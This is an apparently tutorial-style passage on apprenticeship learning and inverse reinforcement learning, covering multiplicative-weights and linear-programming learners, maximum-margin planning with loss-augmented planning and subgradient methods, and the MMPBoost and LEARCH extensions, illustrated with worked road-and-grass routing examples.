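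This is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The learner can always get at least zero by acting like the expert, so v* is never negative. When v* is positive, the learner beats the expert by at least v* under every reward that has the right signs.

Suppose a driver circles on the grass for two moves before taking the road. The driver's totals are 3.32 for road and 1.90 for grass, and lower is better for both. The projection method would have reproduced the circling. A vehicle that takes the road directly on 61 per cent of trips and crosses the grass on the rest has totals of 2.48 and 1.07. It is better by 0.83 on each feature, so v* is 0.83 however the opponent divides the weight between road and grass.

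Solving the game directly is hopeless, since the learner has one option for every deterministic policy. Syed and Schapire used the multiplicative-weights algorithm, which Freund and Schapire had developed for very large games. It begins with equal weights on all k features. In each of T rounds, a planner computes the best policy for the current weights, and the algorithm then updates the weight of each feature i:

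w_i ← w_i · β^(g_i), with g_i = ((1−γ)(μ_i − μ_E,i) + 2)/4 and β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)).

Here μ_i is the new policy's total for feature i. Since β is below 1, features on which the learner is ahead of the expert lose weight relative to those on which it is behind, so the latter count for more in choosing the next policy. The weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. The output is an equal mixture of all T policies.

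With k features, the number of rounds needed grows with ln k, compared with k ln k for the projection method. Going from 64 features to 128 raises ln k by 17 per cent but more than doubles k ln k. Each round takes about the same amount of computation in both methods, because both solve one planning problem and calculate the feature totals once.

Syed and Schapire compared the projection method with the game-playing learner on a motorway, using features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. One expert drove fast but carelessly, with 1.1 collisions per second. The projection method copied that rate, while the game-playing learner drove at the same speed with 0.5 collisions per second. A second expert drove slowly, had 2.23 collisions per second and kept leaving the road. The projection method copied this too, but the game-playing learner drove at medium speed and hit nothing.

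They also ran the algorithm without an expert, by setting μ_E to zero, and the learner again drove at medium speed with no collisions. On these measures, its good driving came entirely from the signs and not from the terrible expert. The method therefore depends on the signs being right. It could not learn the "nasty" style from 2004, because it would treat the collisions as mistakes. A user who is unsure of a feature's sign can include both the feature and its negative, but doing this for every feature forces v* to zero, and the learner goes back to mimicking the expert.

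### One linear program

Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, dispensed with the rounds altogether. Feature totals are linear in the occupancy measure ρ, and so is the flow condition that every occupancy measure meets. The whole game therefore fits into one linear program:

maximise B

subject to B ≤ Σ ρ(s,a) f_i(s,a) − μ_E,i for every feature i, with ρ non-negative and satisfying the flow condition in every state.

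B is the learner's smallest lead over the expert on any feature, and its largest possible value is v*. The solution ρ corresponds to a single policy, so there is no need to pick one at random from a mixture. Occupancy measures also let the older methods replace a mixture with a single policy. Averaging the occupancy measures of the policies in the mixture, using the mixture's weights, gives the occupancy measure of a single policy with the same feature totals as the mixture.

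The linear program was much faster. On a 48 × 48 grid with a feature for every cell, it reached 95 per cent of the expert's value in 11 seconds, while the multiplicative-weights algorithm took 1,402 seconds with its faster planner. On a 256 × 256 grid with 64 features, the times were 589 and 1,470 seconds.

The linear program did worse when the expert's priorities were not the true ones. Syed and colleagues built three motorway drivers, each perfect on one feature and mediocre on the other two, and scored everyone under 10,000 random sets of weights:

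| Expert is perfect at | Expert's value | Multiplicative weights | Linear program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving fast | 8.25 | 9.83 | 8.84 |
| Avoiding collisions | 6.32 | 8.76 | 7.26 |
| Staying on the road | 7.49 | 9.74 | 8.12 |

They attribute this to ties between policies. No policy can beat the expert on a feature where the expert is perfect, so v* is zero, and every policy that is at least as good as the expert on all features is an equally good solution to the program. If the expert drives up and down the road forever and never touches grass, the program may return either the direct road route or the endless driving. The multiplicative-weights algorithm never returns the endless driving, because it always keeps some weight on the penalty for driving on road.

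### Whether matching is too much to ask

In their 2006 paper on maximum-margin planning, Ratliff and colleagues objected that feature matching relies on the strong assumptions that the expert acts almost optimally in an MDP and that the learner can match the expert's feature totals. They pointed out that a learner that could match these totals would be near-optimal simultaneously for every cost function linear in the features.

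Abbeel and Ng don't require an optimal expert, and their learner only has to do as well as the expert under each cost function. If road cost far more than grass, an expert who took the road would do badly, and so would the learner. The learner can in principle match the expert's feature totals whenever both act in the same MDP, because the expert's own policy produces them.

When the totals come from a handful of recordings, or when a robot can't do what the human did, the estimated μ_E may lie outside the polytope of reachable totals. Zahavy and colleagues show that the projection method still converges to the nearest reachable point if α is kept between 0 and 1. By the original inequality, the learner's loss relative to the estimated totals is at most the distance from that point to μ_E.

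Which feature totals are nearest to the expert's depends on the features' units. In *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, Neu and Szepesvári (2012) criticise the 2004 algorithm for needing correctly scaled features. If an engineer records slope in degrees instead of radians, the slope values become about 57 times larger, and a learner that can't match every total will match slope more closely at the expense of the other features.

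Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) note in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that matching the expert's feature totals is both necessary and sufficient for equal performance when the learner knows nothing about the reward weights. If the totals differ, a weight vector w that points from the learner's totals towards the expert's gives a reward under which the learner does worse. Relaxing the requirement takes either a different aim or extra knowledge, such as the signs of the weights, as in Syed and Schapire's work.

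The stronger part of Ratliff and colleagues' objection comes from their different aim. They wanted to show the learner routes on several maps, with different starts and goals, and have it plan on maps it had never seen. A policy for one map, or a mixture of such policies, is no use on another. Only the weights carry over, and the 2004 method's guarantee does not cover them.

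## 2006: maximum-margin planning

Ratliff and colleagues learned a single set of weights from an expert's routes on several maps. Their method, maximum-margin planning, evaluates the weights by the routes a planner computes from them. On every training map, the expert's route must outscore each other route by a margin that grows with the difference between the two routes.

### Predicting a whole route

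The growing margin comes from structured prediction, the part of machine learning that deals with answers made of many connected parts. In *Max-Margin Markov Networks* (2003), Taskar, Guestrin and Koller worked on reading handwritten words of about eight letters. They scored whole words, using features of the letter images and of pairs of neighbouring letters, and picked the word with the highest score. The pair features capture which letters often follow others, which a program that classifies each letter separately ignores. Their method is a linear classifier with one class for every eight-letter string, about 209 billion classes.

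With so many classes, a single margin for all of them makes little sense, because a reading with one wrong letter is much better than one with eight. Taskar and colleagues therefore required the correct word to score higher than each alternative by a margin proportional to the number of wrong letters in that alternative.

A route also consists of connected parts. Ratliff and colleagues remark in *Learning to Search* that predicting separately whether each cell of a map lies on the route is unlikely to succeed, because it ignores which cells are neighbours. A planner searches only connected routes and already finds the one with the highest score. If a map had just two possible routes, with a loss of 1 for taking the wrong one, maximum-margin planning would reduce to an ordinary support vector machine.

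### Maps, routes and losses

Each training example i is a Markov decision process without a reward, together with a demonstration. It has its own map, start, goal and transition probabilities, and the maps can differ in size as long as they have the same kinds of features. The demonstration can be a single route or a complete policy.

In Ratliff and colleagues' notation, μ is a plan's occupancy measure and μ_i is the expert's. The matrix F_i has one column of features for each state-action pair, so F_iμ is the list of the plan's feature totals and w·F_iμ is its total reward. Any discount factor goes into the transition probabilities.

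Every example also has a *loss*, which measures how far a plan departs from the expert's. It assigns a non-negative number l_i(s,a) to each state-action pair, and the loss of a plan is the sum l_i·μ. For routes, the simplest loss counts the cells that the planner visits but the expert did not. Ratliff and colleagues got somewhat better results from a smoothed version, which rises gradually with distance from the expert's route, so a path running alongside it incurs only a small loss. When moves have uncertain outcomes, the loss can penalise choosing a different action in a state the expert reaches, or entering states the expert avoids.

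The loss must be a sum over state-action pairs because the method later adds it to the rewards of individual moves. This rules out some natural measures, such as the greatest distance between the two routes.

### The quadratic program

Maximum-margin planning solves the following problem for n examples:

minimise (λ/2)‖w‖² + (1/n) Σ_i β_i ζ_i^q

subject to w·F_iμ_i + ζ_i ≥ max over μ of [ w·F_iμ + l_i·μ ] for every example i.

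If ζ_i is zero, the constraint requires the expert's reward to exceed that of every other plan by at least that plan's loss. The required margin is therefore 1 for a plan that differs from the expert's by one cell and rises to 50 for a plan that differs by 50 cells.

The term ‖w‖² fixes the scale, as it does in a classifier, by favouring short weights. The *slack* ζ_i is the amount by which example i falls short of its margins. The user sets λ, which balances short weights against small shortfalls. The exponent q is 1 or 2, and the positive constants β_i can stop long routes from counting for more than short ones.

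In Ng and Russell's formulation, a reward that is zero everywhere explains every expert's behaviour. Maximum-margin planning penalizes this reward because under it the expert's plan scores no higher than any other, so the slack equals the largest loss that any plan can have.

A small example shows what the program returns. Suppose a map offers three routes, and the expert takes route A, which has six road cells. Route B has four grass cells. Route C uses three of A's road cells and then two grass cells. The loss counts cells off A. In terms of costs, A has to be cheaper than B by 4 and cheaper than C by 2:

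4 × grass − 6 × road ≥ 4

3 × road + 2 × grass − 6 × road ≥ 2.

Both conditions reduce to grass ≥ 1 + 1.5 × road. If the road weight must be at least 0.1, the smallest weights that meet the margins are 0.1 for road and 1.15 for grass.

| Route | Road cells | Grass cells | Loss | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (the expert's) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4.6 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.6 |

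A fixed margin of 4 for both rival routes would have raised the cost of grass to 2.15. Route C would have determined that figure, even though it is more like the expert's route and confusing it with A does less harm.

The minimum cost for road is also necessary. Without it, the shortest weight vector that meets both margins has −0.46 for road and 0.31 for grass. Each road cell then lowers the total cost of a route, so on a map with a loop of road the vehicle would keep circling and never arrive.

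### How much one map determines

The expert's choice of A shows only that a grass cell costs at least 1.5 times as much as a road cell. The program's ratio of 11.5 comes from the minimum road cost and the unit of loss, not from the expert. If each stray cell counted half as much in the loss, the ratio would be 6.5. On a new map, a planner using the ratio of 11.5 would drive over 11 road cells to avoid one grass cell, even if the expert would not.

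A second map can correct this. Suppose the expert crosses two grass cells instead of taking a detour of eight road cells. The detour has a loss of 8 because none of its cells are on the expert's route, so the new condition is 8 × road − 2 × grass ≥ 8. The smallest weights that satisfy both maps are 2 for road and 4 for grass. The two demonstrations place the true ratio of grass to road between 1.5 and 4, and the program now returns 2. Halving the loss per cell would halve both weights and leave the ratio unchanged.

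Training on demonstrations from many maps can therefore limit a trade-off from both sides, which reduces the influence of the program's arbitrary choices on the answer. Those choices still determine the answer when no demonstration sets an upper limit.

The scale of the features is another such choice, as it was in Abbeel and Ng's method. Ratliff and colleagues later acknowledged that a feature with a much wider range of values than the rest can dominate the cost function because the program penalizes large weights.

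### From all policies to one value function

Each constraint contains a maximum over all policies, which are far too numerous to check one by one. Linear-programming duality replaces the maximum with a manageable set of conditions. Oh's lecture slides, *Robot Learning*, work through the algebra as follows.

Fix the weights, and let r(s,a) = w·f_i(s,a) + l_i(s,a), the reward of a move plus its loss. The right-hand side of the constraint is then a linear program:

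maximise Σ μ(s,a) r(s,a)

subject to Σ_a μ(s,a) − Σ p(s|s′,a) μ(s′,a) = p₀(s) for every state s, with μ ≥ 0.

The equation is the flow condition that every occupancy measure meets, with p₀(s) the chance of starting in s. Now choose any number v(s) for each state, multiply the flow condition for s by v(s), and add up all the conditions. After collecting the terms that contain the same μ(s,a), the result is

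Σ μ(s,a) [ v(s) − Σ p(s′|s,a) v(s′) ] = Σ p₀(s) v(s).

Suppose that v satisfies

v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + Σ p(s′|s,a) v(s′) for every s and a.

Each bracket is then at least r(s,a). Since μ is never negative, the left-hand side is at least the plan's total, Σ μ(s,a) r(s,a). So Σ p₀(s) v(s) is an upper limit on what any policy can collect. By the duality theorem, the lowest such limit equals the maximum. The condition on v is the Bellman optimality equation with "at least" in place of "equals", and the smallest v that satisfies it is the optimal value function for the reward r.

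To be at least as large as a maximum, a number has to beat every candidate. To be at least as large as a minimum, it has to beat only one. The learning program can therefore treat v_i as a further set of unknowns and look for a single suitable choice:

minimise (λ/2)‖w‖² + (1/n) Σ_i β_i ζ_i^q over w, ζ and v

subject to w·F_iμ_i + ζ_i ≥ Σ p₀(s) v_i(s)

and v_i(s) ≥ w·f_i(s,a) + l_i(s,a) + Σ p_i(s′|s,a) v_i(s′) for every i, s and a.

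*Learning Structured Prediction Models* (Taskar, Chatalbashev and colleagues, 2005) had used the same technique, embedding a prediction problem in the learning problem, for tasks such as matching.

The problem now has only linear and quadratic terms, so standard software can in principle solve it. But a map of a million cells with eight moves in each adds eight million constraints and a million extra unknowns, and every further example adds more. Solving the program is at least as hard as solving one such Markov decision process by linear programming, which is slow compared with A*. Ratliff and colleagues give this formulation but use an algorithm that needs only a planner.

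### Loss-augmented planning

At the solution each slack is exactly as large as it has to be, since any excess would add to the objective for nothing. So

ζ_i = max over μ of [ w·F_iμ + l_i·μ ] − w·F_iμ_i.

This is never negative, because the expert's own plan, with a loss of zero, is one of the candidates in the maximum. Putting the expression into the objective removes the constraints and leaves a function of w alone:

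c(w) = (λ/2)‖w‖² + (1/n) Σ_i β_i ( max over μ of [ w·F_iμ + l_i·μ ] − w·F_iμ_i )^q.

This form is called a hinge loss, after the shape of its graph. In the example, when the cost of road is 0.1, the slack is 4.6 minus four times the cost of grass until the cost of grass reaches 1.15, and zero after that.

Both terms inside the maximum are sums over the same state-action pairs, so one can find the plan that most violates its margin by adding l_i(s,a) to the reward of every move and running the ordinary planner. This is called *loss-augmented planning*. With costs instead of rewards, one subtracts the loss from the cost of each cell, which makes cells away from the expert's route appear to have a lower cost than they do. *Learning to Search* describes this discount as a handicap during training. If the expert's route still has the lowest cost under the handicap, it beats every other route by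 the full margin once the handicap is removed.

The slack also limits the loss that the learner cares about. Let μ̂ be the plan that the planner chooses under the learned reward, without the handicap. It scores at least as much as the expert's plan, so

ζ_i ≥ w·F_iμ̂ + l_i·μ̂ − w·F_iμ_i ≥ l_i·μ̂.

Reducing the slack to 3 guarantees that the planner's route on that training map has at most three stray cells. The loss is much harder to minimise directly because its value jumps whenever a small change in the weights makes the planner switch routes. The hinge function is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one.

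In *Large Margin Methods for Structured and Interdependent Output Variables*, Tsochantaridis, Joachims and colleagues (2005) compared two ways to bring a loss into a classifier. One scales the margin, and the other keeps every margin at 1 and multiplies any shortfall by the rival's loss. They proved that the slack limits the loss under either rule, but they saw two drawbacks in scaled margins. The answer depends on the unit of loss, as it did on the single map above, and a route that no planner would choose can outweigh closer rivals. For example, a route with a loss of 100 that costs 90 more than the expert's has a shortfall of 10, which can hide a near miss with a shortfall of 1.

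For planning, though, scaled margins have a practical advantage. Under the alternative rule, the route that violates the margin most is the one with the largest product of total loss and total shortfall, and a planner can't find it by changing the costs of single cells.

### The subgradient

The hinge function has corners wherever two plans tie, so it does not have a gradient everywhere. Ratliff and colleagues use a *subgradient*, any vector g for which

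c(w′) ≥ c(w) + g·(w′ − w) for every w′.

A flat surface with slope g touches the function at w and does not rise above it anywhere. Where the function is smooth, the gradient is the only vector g with this property.

One planning run supplies a subgradient. Let μ* be the loss-augmented plan for the current w, and take q = 1. For other weights w′, the maximum is at least what μ* would score under them:

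max over μ of [ w′·Fμ + l·μ ] ≥ w′·Fμ* + l·μ* = ( w·Fμ* + l·μ* ) + (w′ − w)·Fμ*.

Subtracting w′·Fμ_i from both sides gives

ζ_i(w′) ≥ ζ_i(w) + (w′ − w)·F(μ* − μ_i).

So F(μ* − μ_i) is a subgradient of the slack. Adding the examples together, and including the gradient of the regulariser, (λ/2)‖w‖², gives

g = (1/n) Σ_i β_i F_i(μ*_i − μ_i) + λw.

With q = 2, each example's term also gets a factor of 2ζ_i, so the examples with the largest shortfalls get the most weight. If two plans tie, either can be used.

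The expression compares the feature totals of the planned route with those of the expert's route. A step against g lowers the reward of features that the planned route has more of than the expert's route, and raises the reward of those it has less of. In *Learning to Search*, w stands for costs, so the difference changes sign to F(μ_i − μ*_i), but the effect is the same.

Abbeel and Ng's projection method also took the difference between the expert's totals and the learner's, but used it directly as the reward for the next round. Maximum-margin planning accumulates these differences in w, so w retains information from earlier rounds and other maps.

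### The algorithm

The complete procedure is short:

1. Set w to zero, and choose λ, the number of rounds T and a step size α_t for each round.
2. On each training map, compute the loss-augmented reward w·f_i(s,a) + l_i(s,a) of every move. Run the planner on these rewards and record how often its plan visits each state-action pair, μ*_i.
3. Compute the subgradient g.
4. Replace w with w − α_t g.
5. If the planner puts limits on the costs, move w back inside them.
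6. Return to step 2 until T rounds are complete, then output w.

For routes on a map, the program computes F_iμ*_i by adding up the features along the planned route, which requires no matrix multiplication.

The table below shows the algorithm's run on the road-and-grass map, with a step size of 0.1 and no regulariser. The three middle columns give each route's total cost minus its loss.

| Round | Costs of road and grass | Route A | Route B | Route C | Planner's choice |
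| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 | −4 | −2 | B |
| 2 | 0.1 and 0.4 | 0.6 | −2.4 | −0.9 | B |
| 3 | 0.1 and 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.8 | −0.1 | B |
| 4 | 0.1 and 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | A |

Whenever the planner picks B, the step adds 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 to the cost of grass and subtracts 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 from the cost of road. Step 5 then returns the cost of road to its minimum of 0.1. In round 4 the planner picks the expert's route, the difference in feature totals is zero, and learning stops.

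Without the handicap, the algorithm would have stopped after one update, because with grass at 0.4, route A already costs 0.6, against 1.6 for B and 1.1 for C. The next two updates build up the margin. They take the cost of grass slightly past 1.15 because each one moves it by 0.4 and no regulariser brings it back down.

### Keeping costs positive

A* needs every cost to be above zero. If a move had a negative cost, the vehicle could keep lowering the total by repeating it, and A* would have no valid lower bound on the remaining cost to guide its search.

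Step 5 enforces this requirement. If no feature is ever negative, it is enough to forbid negative cost weights, and the program simply sets any that appear to zero. This can still leave a cell with a cost of exactly zero. A stricter version demands that w·f(s,a) be at least some positive constant m for each state-action pair. The program finds the pair that violates the demand most, moves w the shortest distance that repairs it,

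w ← w + f(s,a) (m − w·f(s,a)) / ‖f(s,a)‖²,

and repeats until no violations remain. The result may not be the nearest permitted point, but it doesn't have to be. The theory requires only that the correction never takes w further from any permitted set of weights.

Subtracting the loss can itself make costs negative, as it does in the first three rounds of the example. This is harmless when there are only three fixed routes, but on a real map a loss-augmented planner could circle forever through negative-cost cells away from the expert's route. One remedy is to scale the loss so that each cell's loss stays below the minimum cost.

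The same step can enforce prior knowledge. For example, if an engineer requires one kind of terrain to have at least twice the cost of another, the program projects w onto weights that satisfy this requirement. Ratliff and colleagues suggest two other ways to include prior knowledge. The loss can mark certain cells as poor choices, so that the expert's route must beat routes through them by a wide margin. The regulariser can also measure w's distance from an earlier estimate instead of from zero, which is close to the usual rule in inverse optimisation.

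### Convergence at a constant step size

The subgradient method does not improve at every step. Its step sizes are fixed in advance, and a step can overshoot a corner and make the objective worse. Ratliff and colleagues' first theorem limits how far it can end up from the best weights, w_min. If the step size is a constant α no larger than 1/λ, and the subgradients near the minimum have length at most G, then after t rounds

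‖w_t − w_min‖² ≤ (1 − αλ)^t ‖w₀ − w_min‖² + αG²/λ.

The proof expands the squared distance after one step:

‖w − αg − w_min‖² = ‖w − w_min‖² − 2α g·(w − w_min) + α²‖g‖².

The regulariser makes the objective strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in all directions, so g·(w − w_min) is at least (λ/2)‖w − w_min‖². Each round therefore multiplies the squared distance to w_min by at most 1 − αλ and adds at most α²G². Later rounds shrink these additions, so their total contribution never exceeds αG²/λ.

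The first term of the bound shrinks by a constant factor each round, which is called a linear rate. The second term does not shrink, so the theorem guarantees only that w reaches a region around the minimum. Step sizes that decrease as 1/t bring w to the minimum itself, but more slowly.

Adding a regulariser with λ = 0.1 to the example shows this behaviour. The cost of grass climbs to 1.19, drifts down by 1 per cent per round until it falls below 1.15, jumps to 1.53 and starts to drift down again. It keeps moving between about 1.14 and 1.54 for ever. The longest subgradient is about 7.2, so the theorem guarantees only that the weights stay within 7.2 of the best ones, which are just 1.15 long. To guarantee a distance of 0.1, the step size would have to be about 0.00002. The first term would then take some 360,000 rounds to halve, so the theorem is a poor guide to running time, although it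 establishes that the method is sound.

### Learning one map at a time

The second theorem deals with a robot that learns as it goes. On each map it plans a route with its current weights, sees the correct route or a correction, and takes one subgradient step of size 1/(iλ) after map i. The theorem assumes that the features in each state have length at most 1. It also assumes that some fixed weights w*, chosen with hindsight, meet every margin on every map without slack. The total loss of the robot's own routes over n maps is then at most

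(1 + ln n)/λ + nλ‖w*‖².

A small λ makes the first term large, and a large λ the second. Setting λ = √(1 + ln n) / (‖w*‖√n) balances them, and the total is at most

2‖w*‖ √(n(1 + ln n)).

(Ratliff and colleagues print the last expression without the 2, which doesn't affect how it grows.) This is *sublinear* in n. With 100 times as many maps, the total loss grows only a little more than tenfold, so the average loss per map approaches zero. Choosing λ this way requires knowing the number of maps and the length of w* beforehand.

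This result depends on margins that grow with the loss. According to Ratliff and colleagues, if the method required the same margin over every wrong route, the bound would be much weaker and would grow with the size of the map.

The condition on the features, however, is too weak. Each cell in the road-and-grass example has features of length 1, and the costs 0.1 and 1.15 meet every margin. A robot that starts with both costs at 0.1 takes route B, which costs 0.4 against 0.6 for A, and has a loss of 4. This exceeds the bound for a single map, which is 2 × 1.15 = 2.3. The theorem builds on results by Hazan and colleagues on online optimisation, in which the bound depends on the length of the subgradients. Here the subgradients add up features over whole routes, so the condition should apply to the features' totals over a route. An engineer can satisfy it by scaling the features down, but w*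 then grows by the same factor, and the guarantee becomes weaker for long routes.

The other assumption, that perfect weights exist, is unrealistic for human drivers. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2007) removed it in *(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction*. Without it, the bound has an extra term, the total slack of the best weights w* over all the maps. If that slack averages 3 per map, the robot's average loss can also stay near 3.

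"Maximum Margin Planning" also extends the result to maps that the robot has not seen. Suppose the training maps are drawn independently from one source, and the robot plans with the average of all the weight vectors used during learning. With high probability, its expected loss on a new map is then at most the average slack during training plus a term that shrinks as 1/√n. This formally addresses the requirement that Abbeel and Ng's method could not meet. The guarantee applies only to new maps from the same source, so it does not cover a robot trained in woodland and sent into a city.

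Real planners often return good routes instead of optimal ones. The 2007 paper proves that a planner whose score is always within a fixed fraction of the best provides an approximate subgradient of the maximum. It also proves that learning from approximate subgradients raises the long-run average loss by at most a constant factor. Ratliff and colleagues admit that the second result doesn't apply to such planners, because their approximate subgradients are not the kind that its proof needs.

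### Experts who make mistakes

Maximum-margin planning can learn from an expert who sometimes makes mistakes, because its slack variables allow margin constraints to be violated with a penalty in the objective. Ng and Russell's tabular program requires the expert to be optimal in every state.

Suppose ten people drive the road-and-grass map, nine taking route A and one taking route B. No costs can make both routes the winner. With q = 1 and a very small λ, the program returns 0.1 and 1.15, the same costs as without the tenth driver. The slack on the tenth demonstration is 10, because reducing it would create larger shortfalls on the other nine. With q = 2, which Ratliff and colleagues used in their experiments, large shortfalls count for more, so the cost of grass falls to 0.90 and the lead of A over B drops from 4 to 3.

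Slack works less well when all the experts err in the same direction. People often steer farther around obstacles than they need to, for example driving over seven cells where five of the same terrain would do. The shorter route has a lower total cost whatever the cost per cell, so no reward can make the demonstration optimal. Ratliff and colleagues call such demonstrations unachievable and report that a high percentage of human examples are unachievable to a small degree. The slack never reaches zero, and each subgradient step lowers the cost of the terrain a little more. In one of their illustrations, a wide turn over grass lowered the cost of grass until the learner could no longer reproduce another, reasonable route.

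Their remedy was to scale the visit counts of both routes to the same size before comparing them. Seven visits to one kind of terrain and five visits to the same kind then cancel out, so the demonstration no longer influences the learning. For small inconsistencies, they also tried comparing the planner's route with the lowest-cost route inside a corridor around the expert's, instead of the expert's exact route. This makes the objective non-convex, but they found that the solutions were still good with more than a few examples.

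These repairs allow for imperfect behaviour, but none of them models how people make mistakes. Ziebart and colleagues later built such a model, partly because the margin approach works poorly when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour clearly better than every alternative.

### No true reward required

Maximum-margin planning aims to reproduce an expert's behaviour without assuming that the expert has a reward function. Ratliff and colleagues describe it as "agnostic about a real underlying MDP or reward function". The loss measures success by comparing routes. The Markov decision process (MDP) ensures that the predictions are coherent plans, and the reward is the internal setting that makes the planner produce them.

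"Maximum Margin Planning" compares the difference between its method and feature matching to the difference between discriminative and generative learning. A generative handwriting classifier models how people form each letter and uses that model to identify letters. A discriminative classifier needs weaker assumptions because it learns only the boundaries between letters, which it can get right without modelling how people write. Similarly, maximum-margin planning does not make feature matching's assumptions about the expert and aims only to do as well as the best planner of the type it is training.

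Neither theorem involves an expert's reward, and the slack of w* in the 2007 bound accounts for every way a human driver differs from a planner with linear costs. This was useful to the roboticists, who had no reason to think their drivers had a table of terrain costs in their heads.

The learned reward is also less useful because the method does not try to recover the true one. An engineer who assumes that the learned costs of 0.1 and 1.15 reflect how the expert weighs grass against road will be wrong if the expert's own ratio is 2. The error would first matter on a map where a short cut across grass is worth three or four road cells, because the expert would take it but the robot would drive round. If the training maps included no such choice, the slack was zero on all of them, and the training results would not have revealed the error.

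## 2006 to 2010: from test maps to field robots

In 2006, Ratliff and colleagues tested whether a planner that learned from a few maps could also pick sensible routes on maps it had not been trained on. They used A* as the planner and two sets of overhead data.

### One route on the road, one in the trees

The first test used a satellite image. A program sorted its pixels into five colour classes and added blurred copies of the class maps, so that each cell also carried information about its surroundings. The researchers ran the learner twice, changing only the single example path it was given. The planner followed roads in a separate region of the map after an example that followed a road, and stayed among the trees there after an example that kept to the trees. With so few colour classes, the learner can infer a lot from one path, because a route that stays on one colour and passes up short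 cuts across the others already shows that the expert prefers that colour.

The second test used laser readings from a helicopter. The features were the average and spread of height, reflectance and colour in each cell, along with measures of local shape. On held-out terrain the planned route often matched the teacher's. Where it didn't, it still kept to roads and avoided buildings and grass.

The researchers also tried two alternatives on these data. One was a next-action classifier, which used the features of the current cell and the distance and direction to the goal to predict which neighbouring cell the teacher would enter next. It typically predicted 70 to 85 per cent of moves correctly, but its paths matched even the training examples poorly. If errors were independent, a classifier with 85 per cent accuracy would get 20 moves in a row right only 4 per cent of the time.

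The other alternative learned costs from regions that a trainer had marked as low, medium or high cost. The trainer knew the planner well, could adjust the labels after watching the results, and had already seen the costs that maximum-margin planning found for the same data. The resulting cost map looked right, but the routes planned on it were clearly worse. A plausible reason is that a planner needs to know how many cells of road one cell of grass is worth, and people find that harder to judge than how types of terrain rank.

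Most of this evidence is pictures of a few routes. A graph compares the held-out loss of maximum-margin planning with that of the hand-labelled costs, but the paper doesn't give the number of routes behind it or how much they varied. We therefore can't tell from it how often a single demonstration is enough. The researchers also had difficulty designing good features for the next-action classifier, so a better classifier might have narrowed the gap. They did not compare the learned costs with the hand-tuned costs of a working robot, and no robot drove the routes.

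### What a weighted sum can't express

Later in 2006, Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues tested the method on a harder map in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*. The only features were a greyscale satellite image, five blurred copies of it and a constant. The best weighted sum of these gave nearly the same high cost to every cell, so the planner drove almost straight to the goal.

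Linear costs have two weaknesses on such a map. The first is that they cannot give the lowest cost to terrain with a middling feature value. Suppose trees have a brightness of 0.2, road 0.5 and grass 0.8. Whatever weight the learner puts on brightness, the cost of road is halfway between the other two, so it can never be the lowest. An engineer could add a feature for "close to mid-grey", but only after recognising the need for it. The second weakness is a narrow range of costs. If every cell costs between 1 and 1.5, the planner will never choose a detour more than 50 per cent longer than the direct route, however good the road.

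On the project page *Maximum Margin Planning (MMP)*, Ratliff, Bagnell and colleagues describe feature selection as one of roboticists' most frequent complaints about machine learning. *Learning locomotion over rough terrain using terrain templates* (2009) describes the same problem in choosing footholds for legged robots with linear rewards. Kernels, the standard way to make a maximum-margin classifier non-linear, would have worked in principle, but they can need a lot of memory and computing time.

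### Turning the subgradient into a regression problem

The solution was to let the cost be any function c(f) of a cell's features f, and to improve that function a little in each round. For one map, the slack is now

Σ c(f) over the expert's route − min over all routes of Σ [ c(f) − loss ].

As in the linear method, the learner reduces the slack by raising the cost where the loss-augmented planner went and lowering it where the expert went. The correction at each feature vector f is now proportional to the difference between how often the planner and the expert visited cells with those features.

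Applied literally, this rule would change the cost only of cells whose features exactly match those on one of the two routes. The learner would know nothing about the rest of the map. It therefore treats the corrections as training data for a regression. Each cell on the planner's route has a target y of +1, each cell on the expert's route has a target of −1, and the learner fits a function h that minimises

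Σ α_j (y_j − h(f_j))²,

where α_j is the number of visits. Any standard regression method will do, such as a small decision tree or neural network. The function h also gives a value for terrain that neither route crossed.

MMPBoost, the 2006 version, adds h to the map as a new feature, reruns linear maximum-margin planning to set the weights, and repeats. On the greyscale image, the first feature it learned was largely a road detector, although nobody had labelled the roads. On a held-out image, MMPBoost's routes were much closer to the human routes than the linear method's were. MMPBoost also did better than the linear method with extra features that engineers had designed for the image.

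The researchers then used 301 examples from several kilometres of remote-controlled driving to train an obstacle-avoidance system. After a few rounds, its average loss was well below that of a cost system engineers had tuned over weeks of field testing. However, the trained system started with the engineers' feature maps, and the comparison seems to use its training examples.

*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* criticises MMPBoost for training its classifiers only on the example path and the current best path, not on the whole state space. If h sets the cost of unvisited terrain too low, the error corrects itself, because the planner soon goes there and the next round raises the cost. But if h sets the cost too high, the planner stays away and the error may never be discovered.

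### Adding to the logarithm of the cost

A* needs positive costs, and MMPBoost could guarantee them only by solving a linear problem inside every round. The LEARCH algorithms (short for "learning to search"), which Ratliff and colleagues set out in full in *Learning to Search* in 2009, avoid this by adding h to the logarithm of the cost:

s ← s + αh, with c = e^s.

The road-and-grass map from the previous section shows how this works. Route A, the expert's, has six road cells, route B has four grass cells, and route C has three road cells and two grass cells. Every cell starts with a cost of 1. The regression gives −1 for road and +1 for grass, and the step size α is 0.25. The route columns show each route's cost minus its loss.

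| Round | Costs of road and grass | Route A | Route B | Route C | Planner's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 6.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 | B |
| 2 | 0.78 and 1.28 | 4.67 | 1.14 | 2.90 | B |
| 3 | 0.61 and 1.65 | 3.64 | 2.59 | 3.12 | B |
| 4 | 0.47 and 2.12 | 2.83 | 4.47 | 3.65 | A |

The cost of road approaches zero but can't reach it, so this method doesn't need the minimum cost that the linear method required. The final ratio of grass cost to road cost is 4.5, compared with 11.5 from the linear program. With a step size of 0.2, it would have been 5.0. The demonstration still shows only that the ratio is at least 1.5, and the step size now helps determine how far above 1.5 it ends up.

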